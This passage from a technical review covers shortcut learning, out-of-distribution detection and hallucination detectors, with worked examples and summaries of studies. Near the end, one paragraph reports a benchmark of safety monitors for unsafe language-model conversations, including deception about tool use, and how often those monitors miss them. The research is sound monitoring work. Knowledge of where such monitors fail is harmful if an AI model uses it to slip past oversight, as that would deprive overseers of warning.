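More recent methods try to find the shortcut automatically. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), a vision-language model describes the images that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, and those it classifies correctly and confidently. A language model uses the differences to propose possible shortcuts, such as the background or a watermark. Image-editing software then changes the suspected shortcut, and another model checks that the main object is intact. If these edits change the classifier's output more than irrelevant edits of the same kind do, the method retrains the classifier on edited images.

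The table compares this method, called PEEL, with others on the worst combination of label and shortcut. UrbanCars is a set of car pictures with two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 |
| PEEL with generated edits | 80.0 | 72.0 | 42.8 |
| PEEL with exact edits | 93.5 | 94.1 | not available |
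| ShortcutProbe (2025) | 85.6 | 88.5 | 82.4 |
| Deep feature reweighting, with shortcut labels | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 |

Generated edits beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but failed on CelebA. PEEL usually identified the shortcut, so the weak point was the editing. On the benchmarks where Alavi could check, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits actually changed the background from water to land or from land to water. The exact edits came from a library made for the benchmarks, which a developer with a new task wouldn't have. ShortcutProbe, which also works without shortcut labels, did better than generated edits on all three datasets in the table. However, it did not help on two benchmarks of dogs in varied settings, where PEEL did.

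These are tests of classification, and Alavi did not measure OOD detection. If Zhang and Ranganath are right that classification and OOD detection are linked, such methods should help detectors too, but this would need to be tested.

Removing one shortcut also leaves the others in place. In a simplified model, Alavi shows that each shortcut multiplies the odds of a label separately. Suppose the background matches the label in 95% of training images and a watermark in 90%. An unfamiliar object with a familiar background and watermark gets odds of 19 × 9, or 171 to 1, for the class they match. If training removes the background's effect, the watermark still gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90% confidence. In an experiment with bird photographs, removing the background's effect raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. But accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3%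 to 93.5%, because the background no longer outweighed it.

No method can find shortcuts from the training data alone. If every waterbird appears on water, the label could refer to the bird or the water, and the photographs fit both readings equally well. PEEL gets the missing information from the models that propose and check the edits, so it depends on those models being accurate. When Alavi deliberately made 5% of the background edits also replace the bird with one from the other class, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

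### Training on outliers

Developers can train the network on examples of unfamiliar images, called outliers, instead of identifying a shortcut. This method, outlier exposure, adds a loss term that is lowest when the network gives every known class the same probability on an outlier. With ten classes, the term is 2.30 when the network spreads probability evenly and 6.12 when it gives one class 99% and splits the rest evenly among the others.

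Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with and without outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their six tests with new classes. It did not help with handwritten digits, probably because they look so different from the training outliers. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary test images, and reduced it by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed, for example through blur, snow or a different source of photographs. A network trained to give low confidence on a wide range of images may also give low confidence on a blurred photograph of a cat.

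These outliers were not chosen to carry a particular shortcut. For Waterbirds, a developer could use photos of lakes and fields without birds as outliers, which would directly teach the network that water alone is not enough for a confident answer. Li and colleagues did not test this. The developer would again have to suspect the background, although photos of birdless lakes are easier to collect than photos of waterbirds on land.

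Another option is to add a class for everything unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but did poorly on hamsters and mice. Bottles and cans resemble cups, while hamsters look more like porcupines than like anything in the extra class. The method is reasonable when a developer can predict which unfamiliar inputs will turn up, but a self-driving car keeps encountering new kinds.

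### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting points, and their disagreement about an input is a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Bayesian methods apply the same idea to a probability distribution over a network's weights. Both split the uncertainty of the averaged prediction into the average uncertainty of each network and the disagreement between them:

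$$H\big(\mathbb E_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big)=\mathbb E_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big]+I(y;\theta)$$

$H$ is entropy, $\theta$ is the weights of one network, and the last term measures disagreement between networks. Two networks that each give a probability of waterbird are enough to show how this works.

| Network A | Network B | Total uncertainty | Average for each network | Disagreement |
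|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The last row shows what an ensemble would produce for the boat on the lake if both networks had learned to rely on water. Neither their average confidence nor their disagreement would reveal a problem.

Li and colleagues object that disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulates. They illustrated this with a Bayesian final layer that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks using features from a ResNet-18. With more training data, uncertainty about the layer's weights fell, and its detection got worse until it was close to a single ordinary network's.

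The objection is less convincing for whole networks. Enough data can determine the weights of a single linear layer, but many different deep networks may fit the same data perfectly. If every waterbird appears on water, a network that uses the bird and one that uses the water can both fit even an unlimited number of photographs. A Bayesian method that kept both possibilities could still assign high uncertainty to the boat. Whether an ensemble does the same depends on its members learning different rules.

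There is little direct evidence on this, but some results for single networks are discouraging. When Zhang and Ranganath trained ColorMNIST classifiers with a 90% shortcut, accuracy on the balanced test set was 48.9% with no variation between runs, which suggests they all learned to use colour. Alavi trained five networks to tell cats from dogs in images with four strong shortcuts, and all five scored 0% on the worst combination. In an ensemble, such networks would mostly make the same mistakes.

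Disagreement may still be useful when shortcuts are weaker. In one version of PEEL, Alavi replaced the labelled mistakes with images on which the classifier had low confidence or two differently seeded networks disagreed. The method then confirmed the same shortcuts in all nine runs with exact edits. It is unclear how much of this result came from disagreement rather than low confidence. Ordinary ensembles rely on chance to make their members differ, but other methods train networks to disagree.

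### Generative models

Generative models don't rely on features chosen to separate classes, but the likelihood they estimate is only the denominator of the ratio that matters to Li and colleagues:

$$p(\text{OOD}\mid x)\propto\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

In their example, familiar inputs come from $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and OOD inputs from $\mathcal N(2,1)$, so the OOD density divided by the familiar density is $e^{2x-2}$. This ratio is 7.4 at $x=2$ and 0.0025 at $x=-2$, so a good detector should flag the first point and accept the second. But a correct model of the familiar data assigns both points the same density.

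With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, the correct model accepts everything between −1.96 and 1.96, which includes 48% of the OOD inputs. The badly wrong model centred far to the left accepts everything below 1.64, which includes only 36% of the OOD inputs.

The bad model has the higher AUROC only because the OOD inputs happen to lie on the right. If they came from $\mathcal N(-2,1)$ instead, its AUROC would fall from 92% to 8%, while the correct model's would stay at 86%. A developer who doesn't know where the OOD inputs lie would therefore do better with the correct model. The example shows only that a better fit to familiar data needn't improve detection, not that fitting the data is useless.

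Likelihood also depends on details that may not matter for detection. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns how common each breed is would treat a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat, although both are familiar. The model should ignore breed when the goal is to detect other kinds of animal, but it can't learn this from the training data.

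Their experiments with images gave mixed results. They trained generative models of different sizes on celebrity faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 photographs. The models that fitted faces worst also detected poorly, but beyond a certain point, a better fit made detection worse. A newer diffusion model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well on the plants and animals of iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. It could often reconstruct noisy images of textures accurately, even though it had never trained on textures.

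None of these tests used a shared background. A boat on a lake might be especially hard for such a model to detect, because most of the picture is ordinary water and the model computes the likelihood over the whole image.

### Larger models and more data

The strongest reply to Li and colleagues is that pretraining on large, varied datasets improves detection, which they acknowledge. On Textures, the energy score's FPR95 was 64.3% for a ResNet-18 and 38.9% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the largest model they tested.

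They also compared 54 models of nine types. Among models with low or moderate ImageNet accuracy, the AUROC of MSP rose roughly in line with accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, the results varied more, and the pretraining data made a larger difference.

The best-performing models had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD test images come. Their AUROC jumped, while their accuracy hardly changed, because they had already seen the "unknown" classes during pretraining. The result is therefore little evidence that a model can detect classes it has never seen. Broad pretraining is still useful for building a working detector, since it leaves fewer things unfamiliar to the model.

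Li and colleagues argue that larger models still won't solve the problem. Even with features from ViT-G/14 DINOv2, their oracle, the linear classifier trained on examples of the OOD images, left an "irreducible" error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, measured as one minus AUROC. This error fell very slowly as models grew. The best practical detector did worse, mostly because it failed to identify the relevant features. An error of 5% may be acceptable in some uses, but larger models have not closed the gap between the practical detector and the oracle.

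Pretraining also doesn't stop a network from learning a shortcut afterwards. Ming and colleagues, and Zhang and Ranganath, started their Waterbirds classifiers from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds and boats, and the detectors still missed scenes without birds. The pretrained features may have been adequate, but later training may have led the final layer to rely on the wrong ones.

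An experiment by Alavi supports this explanation, at least for classification. On bird photographs with two shortcuts, a pretrained network reached a worst-group accuracy of 98.2% when PEEL retrained the whole network on edited images, and 95.7% when PEEL retrained only the final layer. On the cats and dogs, where the network had no pretraining, the figures were 71.3% and 19.0%. The pretrained network already had features for recognising the bird, so changing how the final layer used them was nearly enough. The other network had never learned to recognise the animal well, so retraining only its final layer could not fix the problem.

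## Confident errors from shortcuts in language models

Language models can make much the same mistake as an image classifier that takes an empty lake for a waterbird. Many people whose surnames end in "kov" were born in Russia, so a model asked where an unknown Mr Volkov was born may confidently name a Russian city. Researchers call plausible but false answers hallucinations. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether hallucination detectors still work when associations like the one between surname and birthplace are strong. In its experiments, the surname is the shortcut, and a person who never appeared in training is the unfamiliar input.

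### Invented people with telling surnames

Wang and colleagues generated profiles of 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They linked surnames to particular values, such as one birth city, and controlled the strength of the link with a number $\rho$. With probability $\rho$, a person got the value linked to their surname. Otherwise, they got one chosen at random from all possible values. At $\rho=0$ the surname therefore carries no information, like the background in Waterbirds at $r=0.5$.

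They trained small language models, similar in design to GPT-2, on descriptions of 10,000 of these people, with 50 differently worded descriptions of each person. They then trained the models to answer questions about 5,000 of them. The descriptions contained no mistakes, so false training data can't explain a false answer.

To see how a stronger link between surname and birth city affects confidence, suppose there are 100 possible cities and a model has learned the link perfectly. The model has never encountered the person in question, and it names the city linked to their surname.

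| | Probability of the named city | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown person, $\rho=0$ | 1% | 100 |
| Unknown person, $\rho=0.5$ | 50.5% | 1.98 |
| Unknown person, $\rho=0.9$ | 90.1% | 1.11 |
| Known person, memorised well | 99% | 1.01 |

Perplexity measures how unlikely a model finds a text. For an answer of $N$ tokens (words or parts of words), it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

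For a one-token answer, as in the table, perplexity is one divided by the token's probability. In the example, every unknown person would still have a higher perplexity than every known one at $\rho=0.9$, but only because the model is exactly 99% confident in its answer for each known person. If its confidence on known people varied between 85% and 100%, the two groups' perplexities would overlap at $\rho=0.9$ but not at $\rho=0.5$.

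Wang and colleagues tested perplexity and four other detectors. Two use the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, and one of these computes it within a sliding window so that a short stretch of uncertainty isn't lost in an average. Another, the attention score, uses the model's attention patterns, which record how strongly it draws on each earlier token. The last is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states to recognise hallucinations. Like the oracle that Li and colleagues trained on OOD images, the probe has the advantage of learning from labelled examples of what it must detect.

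Some of these detectors worked well at $\rho=0$, but AUROC and the share of hallucinations caught at a 5% false alarm rate both fell as $\rho$ rose. By $\rho=0.9$, most of the detectors performed poorly. The models' answers about unknown people also matched the city linked to the surname more often as $\rho$ rose, which is good evidence that the surname was responsible. Ming and colleagues did a similar check and found that their classifier sorted birdless scenes by background.

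Wang and colleagues created the unknown people in this test by changing the middle names of people from the training data, and asked about their birthplaces. A model that gives the original person's birthplace may be treating the new middle name as a misprint, which is less clearly a failure than guessing from the surname. But this can't be the whole explanation, because detectors also did badly at high $\rho$ in a second experiment with randomly generated people. For that experiment, Wang and colleagues continued training an existing language model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on a mixture of web text and the invented profiles.

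The shortcut can also be the wording of a question rather than part of a name. In another version, Wang and colleagues linked a question's wording to the profession that was its correct answer. Perplexity detected hallucinations almost perfectly without this link, but its AUROC fell sharply as the link grew stronger, and most other detectors also got worse.

### Training a model to refuse

Developers can train a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks a fact, instead of adding a detector. Wang and colleagues added questions about people absent from training to the question-and-answer data, with "I don't know" as the correct answer. They tested the models on 5,000 known people and 5,000 new unknown ones. Both groups had the same mix of names, so a model couldn't succeed by refusing to answer about certain surnames.

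As $\rho$ rose, both the refusal rate on unknown people and accuracy on known people fell in models from about 100 million to 1 billion parameters. The larger models had both problems too, but this tenfold range of small models is limited evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

Wang and colleagues conclude that strong correlations suppress the retrieval of knowledge, but their breakdown for a medium-sized model suggests a narrower explanation. The model gave hardly any false answers about people it had learned about, and nearly all of its lost accuracy came from answering "I don't know" too often. It may still have stored the facts but failed to recognise which people it knew. That would explain why it refused some questions it could answer and answered some it should have refused.

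Training a model to refuse one kind of question also did little to make it refuse other kinds. For instance, a model trained to say "I don't know" when asked about unknown people's birth cities did not start saying it when asked about their employers. The refusal data made up a fixed 12% of the training mixture, so covering more kinds of question left fewer examples of each.

### A theorem about confidence thresholds

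Wang and colleagues also prove that high confidence on unseen inputs is unavoidable for a class of simpler models. Their inputs are points on a sphere, each labelled 1 or −1. In a correlated region, a point's position predicts its label 99% of the time, as a surname might predict a birthplace. Everywhere else the label is random, so a model can learn it only by memorising each point. In the theorem, $\rho$ is the share of inputs in the correlated region, whereas in the surname experiments it is the strength of the link between surname and birthplace.

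The best possible prediction at each point is the average label there. Where 1 is the more likely label, this average is $0.99\times1+0.01\times(-1)=0.98$. It is −0.98 where −1 is more likely, and 0 in the coin-toss region.

The models use kernel regression, which predicts a new point's label from the labels of training points, giving more weight to similar points, with similarity measured by a function called the kernel. The size of the prediction, $|f_N(x)|$, serves as the measure of confidence.

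The main theorem covers models that fit every training label exactly and still predict well on new data. For all but a small share $\delta$ of inputs, average confidence in the correlated region is at least

$$0.98-\frac{C}{\delta N^{\alpha}}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $C$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants, and the average is over possible training sets. The second term shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. With enough data, any fixed threshold below 0.98 will therefore accept nearly all unseen inputs in the correlated region. More data makes the problem worse, because the model learns the correlation more accurately.

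The table shows the confidence that three kinds of kernel regression approach with enough data.

| | Training input, correlated region | Unseen input, correlated region | Training input, coin-toss region | Unseen input, coin-toss region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooths out individual labels | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Fits every label and generalises | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0 |
| Only memorises | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

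A model that only memorises would make detection trivial. Its kernel is so narrow that each training point affects only nearby inputs, so its confidence is 1 on training inputs and almost always 0 elsewhere. But this model can't answer new questions, even when the answer is 99% predictable. A model that smooths out individual labels instead fails on some training inputs, because its confidence is close to zero even on coin-toss facts in its training data.

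The theorem doesn't rule out detection for the model that fits every label and generalises. The model's confidence is exactly 1 on training inputs and approaches 0.98 on unseen ones, so with enough data a threshold of 0.99 would separate them. A less reliable shortcut would widen the gap. If labels in the correlated region were 90% predictable, confidence on unseen inputs would approach 0.80. With limited data, however, predictions vary around these values, which can hide a small gap.

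Wang and colleagues also trained ordinary neural networks on data of this kind, and the AUROC of a confidence-based detector fell steadily as the correlated region grew. A detector that caught every unseen coin-toss input but could only guess in the correlated region would show the same trend, with an AUROC of $1-\rho/2$, or 55% at $\rho=0.9$.

The theorem extends to neural networks only when they are so wide that training them is equivalent to kernel regression. Wang and colleagues include transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, among these very wide networks, but real models have limited width and may learn differently.

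### Calibration and detectability

In the theorem, a confidence of 0.98 means the model assigns the likelier label a probability of 99%. That label is right for 99% of unseen inputs in the region, so the model's confidence there is calibrated rather than too high.

The same can be true of surnames. Suppose 1,000 real people did not appear in the training data, and guessing from the surname gives the right answer for 900 of them. A model that gives every guess 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish the 100 errors from the 900 correct answers. The table compares this model with one that gives the same answers with different confidence.

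| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration error | AUROC for finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses from the surname | 90% | 90% | 0 | 50% |
| Underconfident but informative | 60% | 50% | 0.41 | 100% |

Calibration error here means the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. The second model's confidence does not match how often it is right, yet flagging answers below 55% confidence would catch every error. This is possible because detection requires wrong answers to receive lower confidence than right ones, not confidence to match accuracy.

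A detector given only the name could not find the 100 errors, because the exceptions were chosen at random. Retraining the model to be better calibrated wouldn't help either. Wang and colleagues cite theoretical work, including *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), suggesting that some errors are unavoidable even for a perfectly calibrated model trained on error-free data.

The detectors in the surname experiments instead had to recognise that a person was absent from training. Every answer about such a person counted as a hallucination, because the person had no correct birthplace. The task was possible in principle, since the model had seen some names and not others. The detectors' failure at high $\rho$ is therefore evidence about detecting unfamiliar people, but it doesn't measure how often a confident guess about a real person the model hadn't seen would be wrong.

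### Real questions and entity co-occurrence

Nobody can set $\rho$ for a model trained on a large part of the internet. To test existing models, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, and estimated the strength of each association from Wikipedia. They asked each question ten times and took the most common answer. A language model then extracted the entities, such as people, organisations and places, from the question and the answer. If $A$ is the set of articles that mention the question's entities and $B$ the set that mention the answer's, their overlap is the Jaccard similarity:

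$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

For example, if 20 articles mention the question's entities, 30 mention the answer's and 10 mention both, then $J=10/40=0.25$.

Wang and colleagues divided the questions into five groups by overlap and tested GPT-5, DeepSeek V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. In groups with more overlap, models rated their confidence higher on a scale from 1 to 5, and more of the ten answers agreed. They take this to mean that stronger associations make models more confidently wrong. But these averages appear to combine right and wrong answers, so part of the rise could come from models being right more often when overlap is high.

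The detector results are better evidence, because AUROC compares right and wrong answers within the same group. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every detector got worse as the overlap grew, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap. Wang and colleagues did not test these detectors on GPT-5 or DeepSeek V3, because they could use those models only through an interface that hides their internal states. The evidence against detectors is weaker for GPT-5 than for the two smaller models, and there is no direct evidence for newer models.

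In one example from Wang and colleagues, a model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model named the Association for Computing Machinery. The association's overlap with the term "computer scientist" is 0.0785, about eight times the academy's. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model relied on what is typical of her profession. But the association also overlaps more with Adve's own name (0.0006, compared with 0.0002 for the academy), so the model may instead have drawn on something it had learned about her.

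### Association or fame?

Co-occurrence is an imperfect substitute for $\rho$. It doesn't distinguish a misleading association from a true one, since a correct answer also usually appears in the same articles as its question. Co-occurrence might also reflect how well known the entities are.

Jaccard similarity partly corrects for fame by dividing the number of articles that mention both entities by the number that mention either. Suppose 20,000 articles mention a famous film, 30,000 mention a famous actor and 2,000 mention both. The score is 2,000/48,000, or about 0.04, far below the 0.25 in the earlier example, even though 200 times as many articles mention both. But the score also depends on whether the two entities are similarly well known. An obscure scientist who appears in 20 articles can't have a high score with a society that appears in thousands. Wang and colleagues didn't check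 whether fame differed between their five groups.

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) separated the influence of fame from that of association. They asked six language models questions about who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured fame by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover an entity, and association by the number of articles that mention both the question's entity and the model's answer. They calculated the rank correlation between each signal and the models' confidence in wrong answers, controlling for the other signals.

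With fame held constant, association still correlated with confidence in wrong answers about films (0.18 to 0.50) and songs (0.14 to 0.66). There was almost no correlation for basketball players, perhaps because few articles mention both a player and the city that the model named. Fame also had a separate link to confidence for films, where five of the six models were more confident in better-known wrong answers. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the link between association and confidence showed no sign of weakening from 7 to 32 billion parameters.

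These results make it more plausible that the SimpleQA groups reflect association and not only fame. They don't confirm it, because Ni and colleagues asked different questions and counted shared articles instead of using Jaccard similarity.

Ni and colleagues also provide evidence that association can help identify errors. For ChatGPT's correct answers about songs, a median of 17 articles mentioned both the song and the performer, compared with 4.5 for its wrong answers. Using fame and association to adjust the models' confidence reduced average confidence in wrong answers from 77% to 25% and expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.356 to 0.050. A separate measure of how well confidence matched correctness rose only from 77% to 84%.

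### Errors that resemble recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest independent support for the surname experiments. Cheang and colleagues had two open language models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, complete 12,293 factual statements based on the open database Wikidata. A model trained on many texts that mention Barack Obama and Chicago together may correctly output that he studied there, but it may also wrongly output that he was born there. Cheang and colleagues expected both answers to come from much the same internal process.

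To find these errors, they prevented the model from using the name in the statement and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", because the answer depended strongly on the name. They then tested how well detectors could tell each kind of error from correct answers. These are the results for LLaMA-3-8B.

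| AUROC (%) | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 49 | 86 |
| Popularity of the person or thing asked about | 48 | 87 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 58 | 92 |
| Probe on the internal state at the name | 65 | 91 |
| Probe on the internal state at the last token | 69 | 93 |

Confidence was no better than guessing at finding associated errors, and even the best probe missed many of them. The results for Mistral-7B were similar. Refusal training also worked less well on associated errors. After training on them, LLaMA-3-8B refused to answer in only 33% of new cases of that kind. After training on the other errors, it refused in 82% of new cases, though it also refused 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly.

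Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA-3-8B's errors, so most errors on this dataset were the kind that detectors can find. The share was higher for more popular subjects. Among the least popular subjects, 1% of answers were associated errors and 94% were other errors. Among the most popular, 14% were associated errors and 34% were other errors, so associated errors made up almost a third of all errors. A product whose users mostly ask about famous people would therefore have more errors that are hard to detect.

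The comparison is partly circular. Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors because they resemble correct answers in how strongly they depend on the name, so the two should be somewhat hard to tell apart. Cheang and colleagues also didn't trace any error to a correlation in the training data, as the surname experiments do by design. The two studies make a stronger case together than either does alone, because the surname experiments control the cause of the errors, while Cheang and colleagues use real facts.

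Some confident errors arise without a shortcut. *HACK* (2025) examined wrong answers from models that had the correct knowledge, and found that the models gave between 9% and 43% of these answers with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

### Evidence that detectors can work

Other studies report more success. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that entropy is better than probability-based confidence scores at identifying questions a model can't answer. *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception* (2025) finds that a model's internal states indicate whether it can answer a question before it has produced any of the answer, and that this signal is better on harder questions.

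Both results are compatible with the surname experiments. A model that has learned nothing relevant to a question spreads its probability over many answers, as happens at $\rho=0$ and in most of the errors that Cheang and colleagues could detect. Neither study varied the strength of a misleading association, so they don't show that detectors can catch errors caused by a strong one.

Reported results for hallucination detectors may also be too optimistic. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that leading detectors owed much of their performance on RAGTruth, a standard test set, to a spurious correlation in the data, so the detectors had themselves learned a shortcut. On data from a different distribution, all the methods they analysed performed close to chance. Many evaluations decide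 which answers are wrong using ROUGE, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer. When Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues used measures closer to human judgement in *The Illusion of Progress*, the scores of several established detectors dropped by up to 45.9%.

OOD detectors can still improve other safeguards. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this with MOOD, a benchmark of seven kinds of unsafe conversation that they kept out of a safety classifier's training data. At a false alarm rate of 1%, adding two OOD detectors, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, to the classifier raised the average share of unsafe conversations caught from 38.8% to 45.7%, but the share stayed below 3% for insecure code and for deception about using software tools.

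## Does catching a shift catch the errors?

Even a perfect detector of distribution shift misses some errors and rejects some correct answers, as the earlier example of birds, fog and boats showed. A bird classifier that relies on the background can be right or wrong about both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A gull on water, labelled waterbird | A gull on land, labelled landbird |
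| Unfamiliar input | A gull on water taken with a new kind of camera, labelled waterbird | A boat on a lake, labelled waterbird |

A perfect detector of distribution shift flags the bottom row, and a perfect error monitor flags the right-hand column. Both accept the ordinary gull and flag the boat. Unlike the error monitor, the shift detector flags the new camera, where the model's answer is correct, and accepts the gull on land, where the answer is wrong.

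The gull on land counts as familiar because the Waterbirds training set includes some photographs of waterbirds on land. These are rare, but they come from the training distribution, so an OOD detector should accept them. SPROD has several prototypes per class partly so that it will. This makes it a better OOD detector, but it also means that SPROD will accept the gull on land after the classifier has misclassified it as a landbird.

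Such birds barely reduce the classifier's accuracy while they are rare, but if they become common, accuracy can fall sharply even though no individual photograph is unfamiliar.

### A shift that leaves the outputs unchanged

Suppose a classifier uses only the background. It labels every bird over water a waterbird and every bird over land a landbird, always with 90% confidence. That confidence matches its accuracy on a batch of 500 waterbirds and 500 landbirds with $r=0.9$. In a later batch, $r$ falls to 0.1.

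| | $r=0.9$ | $r=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 450 | 50 |
| Waterbirds on land | 50 | 450 |
| Landbirds on water | 50 | 450 |
| Landbirds on land | 450 | 50 |
| Images labelled waterbird | 500 | 500 |
| Average confidence | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 10% |

With equal classes, the share of images that show water doesn't depend on $r$:

$$P(\text{water})=\tfrac12\,r+\tfrac12\,(1-r)=\tfrac12$$

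The outputs depend only on the background, so their distribution stays the same too. This would hold even if confidence varied with the amount of water, as long as the birds appeared in front of the same collection of backgrounds as before. No test that uses only the labels and confidence scores could distinguish the two batches.

This exact result holds only when the classes are equal in size and the classifier relies completely on the shortcut. In the original Waterbirds set, only 23% of the birds are waterbirds, so a fall in $r$ from 0.95 to 0.05 would raise the share of images with water from about 26% to 74%, which a test on the predicted labels would easily detect. Or suppose that the classifier still predicts the label that matches the background but also gives the bird some weight, so that its confidence is 99% when bird and background agree and 70% when they conflict. Accuracy would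 fall from 90% to 10% as before, but average confidence would also fall, from 96% to 73%. The shift is therefore hardest to detect from the outputs when the classifier ignores the bird completely.

A test on the images themselves could detect the change if its representation encoded both the bird and the background. The test would also have to measure how often each type of bird appears with each background, because only that pairing has changed. In both batches, half of the images show waterbirds and half show water.

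A standard measure of the difference between two sets, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), illustrates this. It compares the average similarity of images within each set with the average similarity between the sets:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb E[k(x,x')]+\mathbb E[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ come from the old batch, $y$ and $y'$ from the new one, and $k$ measures similarity. If $k$ is 1 for two images with the same background and 0 otherwise, the result is zero. If $k$ is 1 only when both the bird and the background match, the result is 0.64.

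With the right representation, very few images would be enough to detect the shift. A random set of ten photographs contains four or more birds on the wrong background only about 1% of the time at $r=0.9$, but almost always at $r=0.1$.

### Tests on whole batches

These methods are called two-sample tests. They estimate how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both batches came from the same distribution. The result applies to the batch as a whole and doesn't identify individual inputs as OOD.

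Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They simulated shifts by adding noise, rotating and zooming images, removing examples of one class, and making small changes designed to fool the classifier. Because tests on raw pixels need a lot of data, they first reduced each image to a few numbers. One method applied a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the classifier's softmax probabilities, measuring the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of old and new probabilities for each class. Another trained a domain classifier to tell new images from old ones. If it does better than chance on held-out images, the two batches differ.

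The softmax test did best overall. It detected 47% of the simulated shifts with 100 new images and 79% with 10,000, while the domain classifier detected 21% and 67%. Rabanser and colleagues call this good news for practitioners because any existing classifier can also serve as a shift detector.

These results may not extend to shortcuts. Earlier theoretical work justified testing the outputs when the proportions of the classes change but the images within each class do not. In the bird batch, the proportions stay the same but the images within each class change. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a shift can leave the reduced representation unchanged, but they speculate that this is extremely unlikely unless someone causes it deliberately. A classifier that relies on a shortcut makes it more likely, because its outputs reflect little besides the shortcut. None of the simulated shifts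 changed how a shortcut was paired with the label, so the experiments don't test this possibility.

In *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a group of patients or images becomes more common than it was when developers validated a system. They consider detectors that examine one image at a time unsuitable for this problem, because every image from the group resembles some of the validation images. In one of their examples, a network that detects tumours in tissue samples from five hospitals was right 86.0% of the time overall but only 75.9% of the time at the hospital where it did worst. If only that hospital adopted the system, accuracy would be about ten points lower than the developers had measured.

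Koch and colleagues compared a domain classifier, a version of MMD with a learned measure of similarity, and the softmax test. The domain classifier detected the hospital shifts very reliably, and the softmax test did much worse. They then repeated the comparison on retinal photographs, using a network that grades diabetic eye damage with 86.8% overall accuracy.

| The new images show only | Grading accuracy (%) | Shift detected from 30 images (%) | Shift detected from 100 images (%) |
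|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-quality photographs | 84.5 | 73 | 100 |
| Patients with further conditions, such as cataract | 84.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Women | 87.9 | 28 | 78 |

The detection rates are for the domain classifier. The softmax test failed completely on the shift towards women. It did much better with the further conditions, which Koch and colleagues suggest may alter the predicted grades. This fits the bird example, since a test on outputs can detect only changes that affect the outputs.

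The two studies rank the tests in opposite orders, and the amount of training data probably explains part of this. Rabanser and colleagues trained the domain classifier on half of the batch being tested, so a batch of 100 gave it only 50 new images. Koch and colleagues trained theirs on a large separate collection that included images from the new setting. Training on only 1% of that collection lowered the detection rate for lower-quality photographs from 100% to 72% with 100 test images. A hospital would therefore need more images than the table suggests to rely on such a test. The shifts also differed. Heavy noise or rotation often changes a classifier's predictions, but a change in the mix of patients may not.

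### Shifts that do no harm

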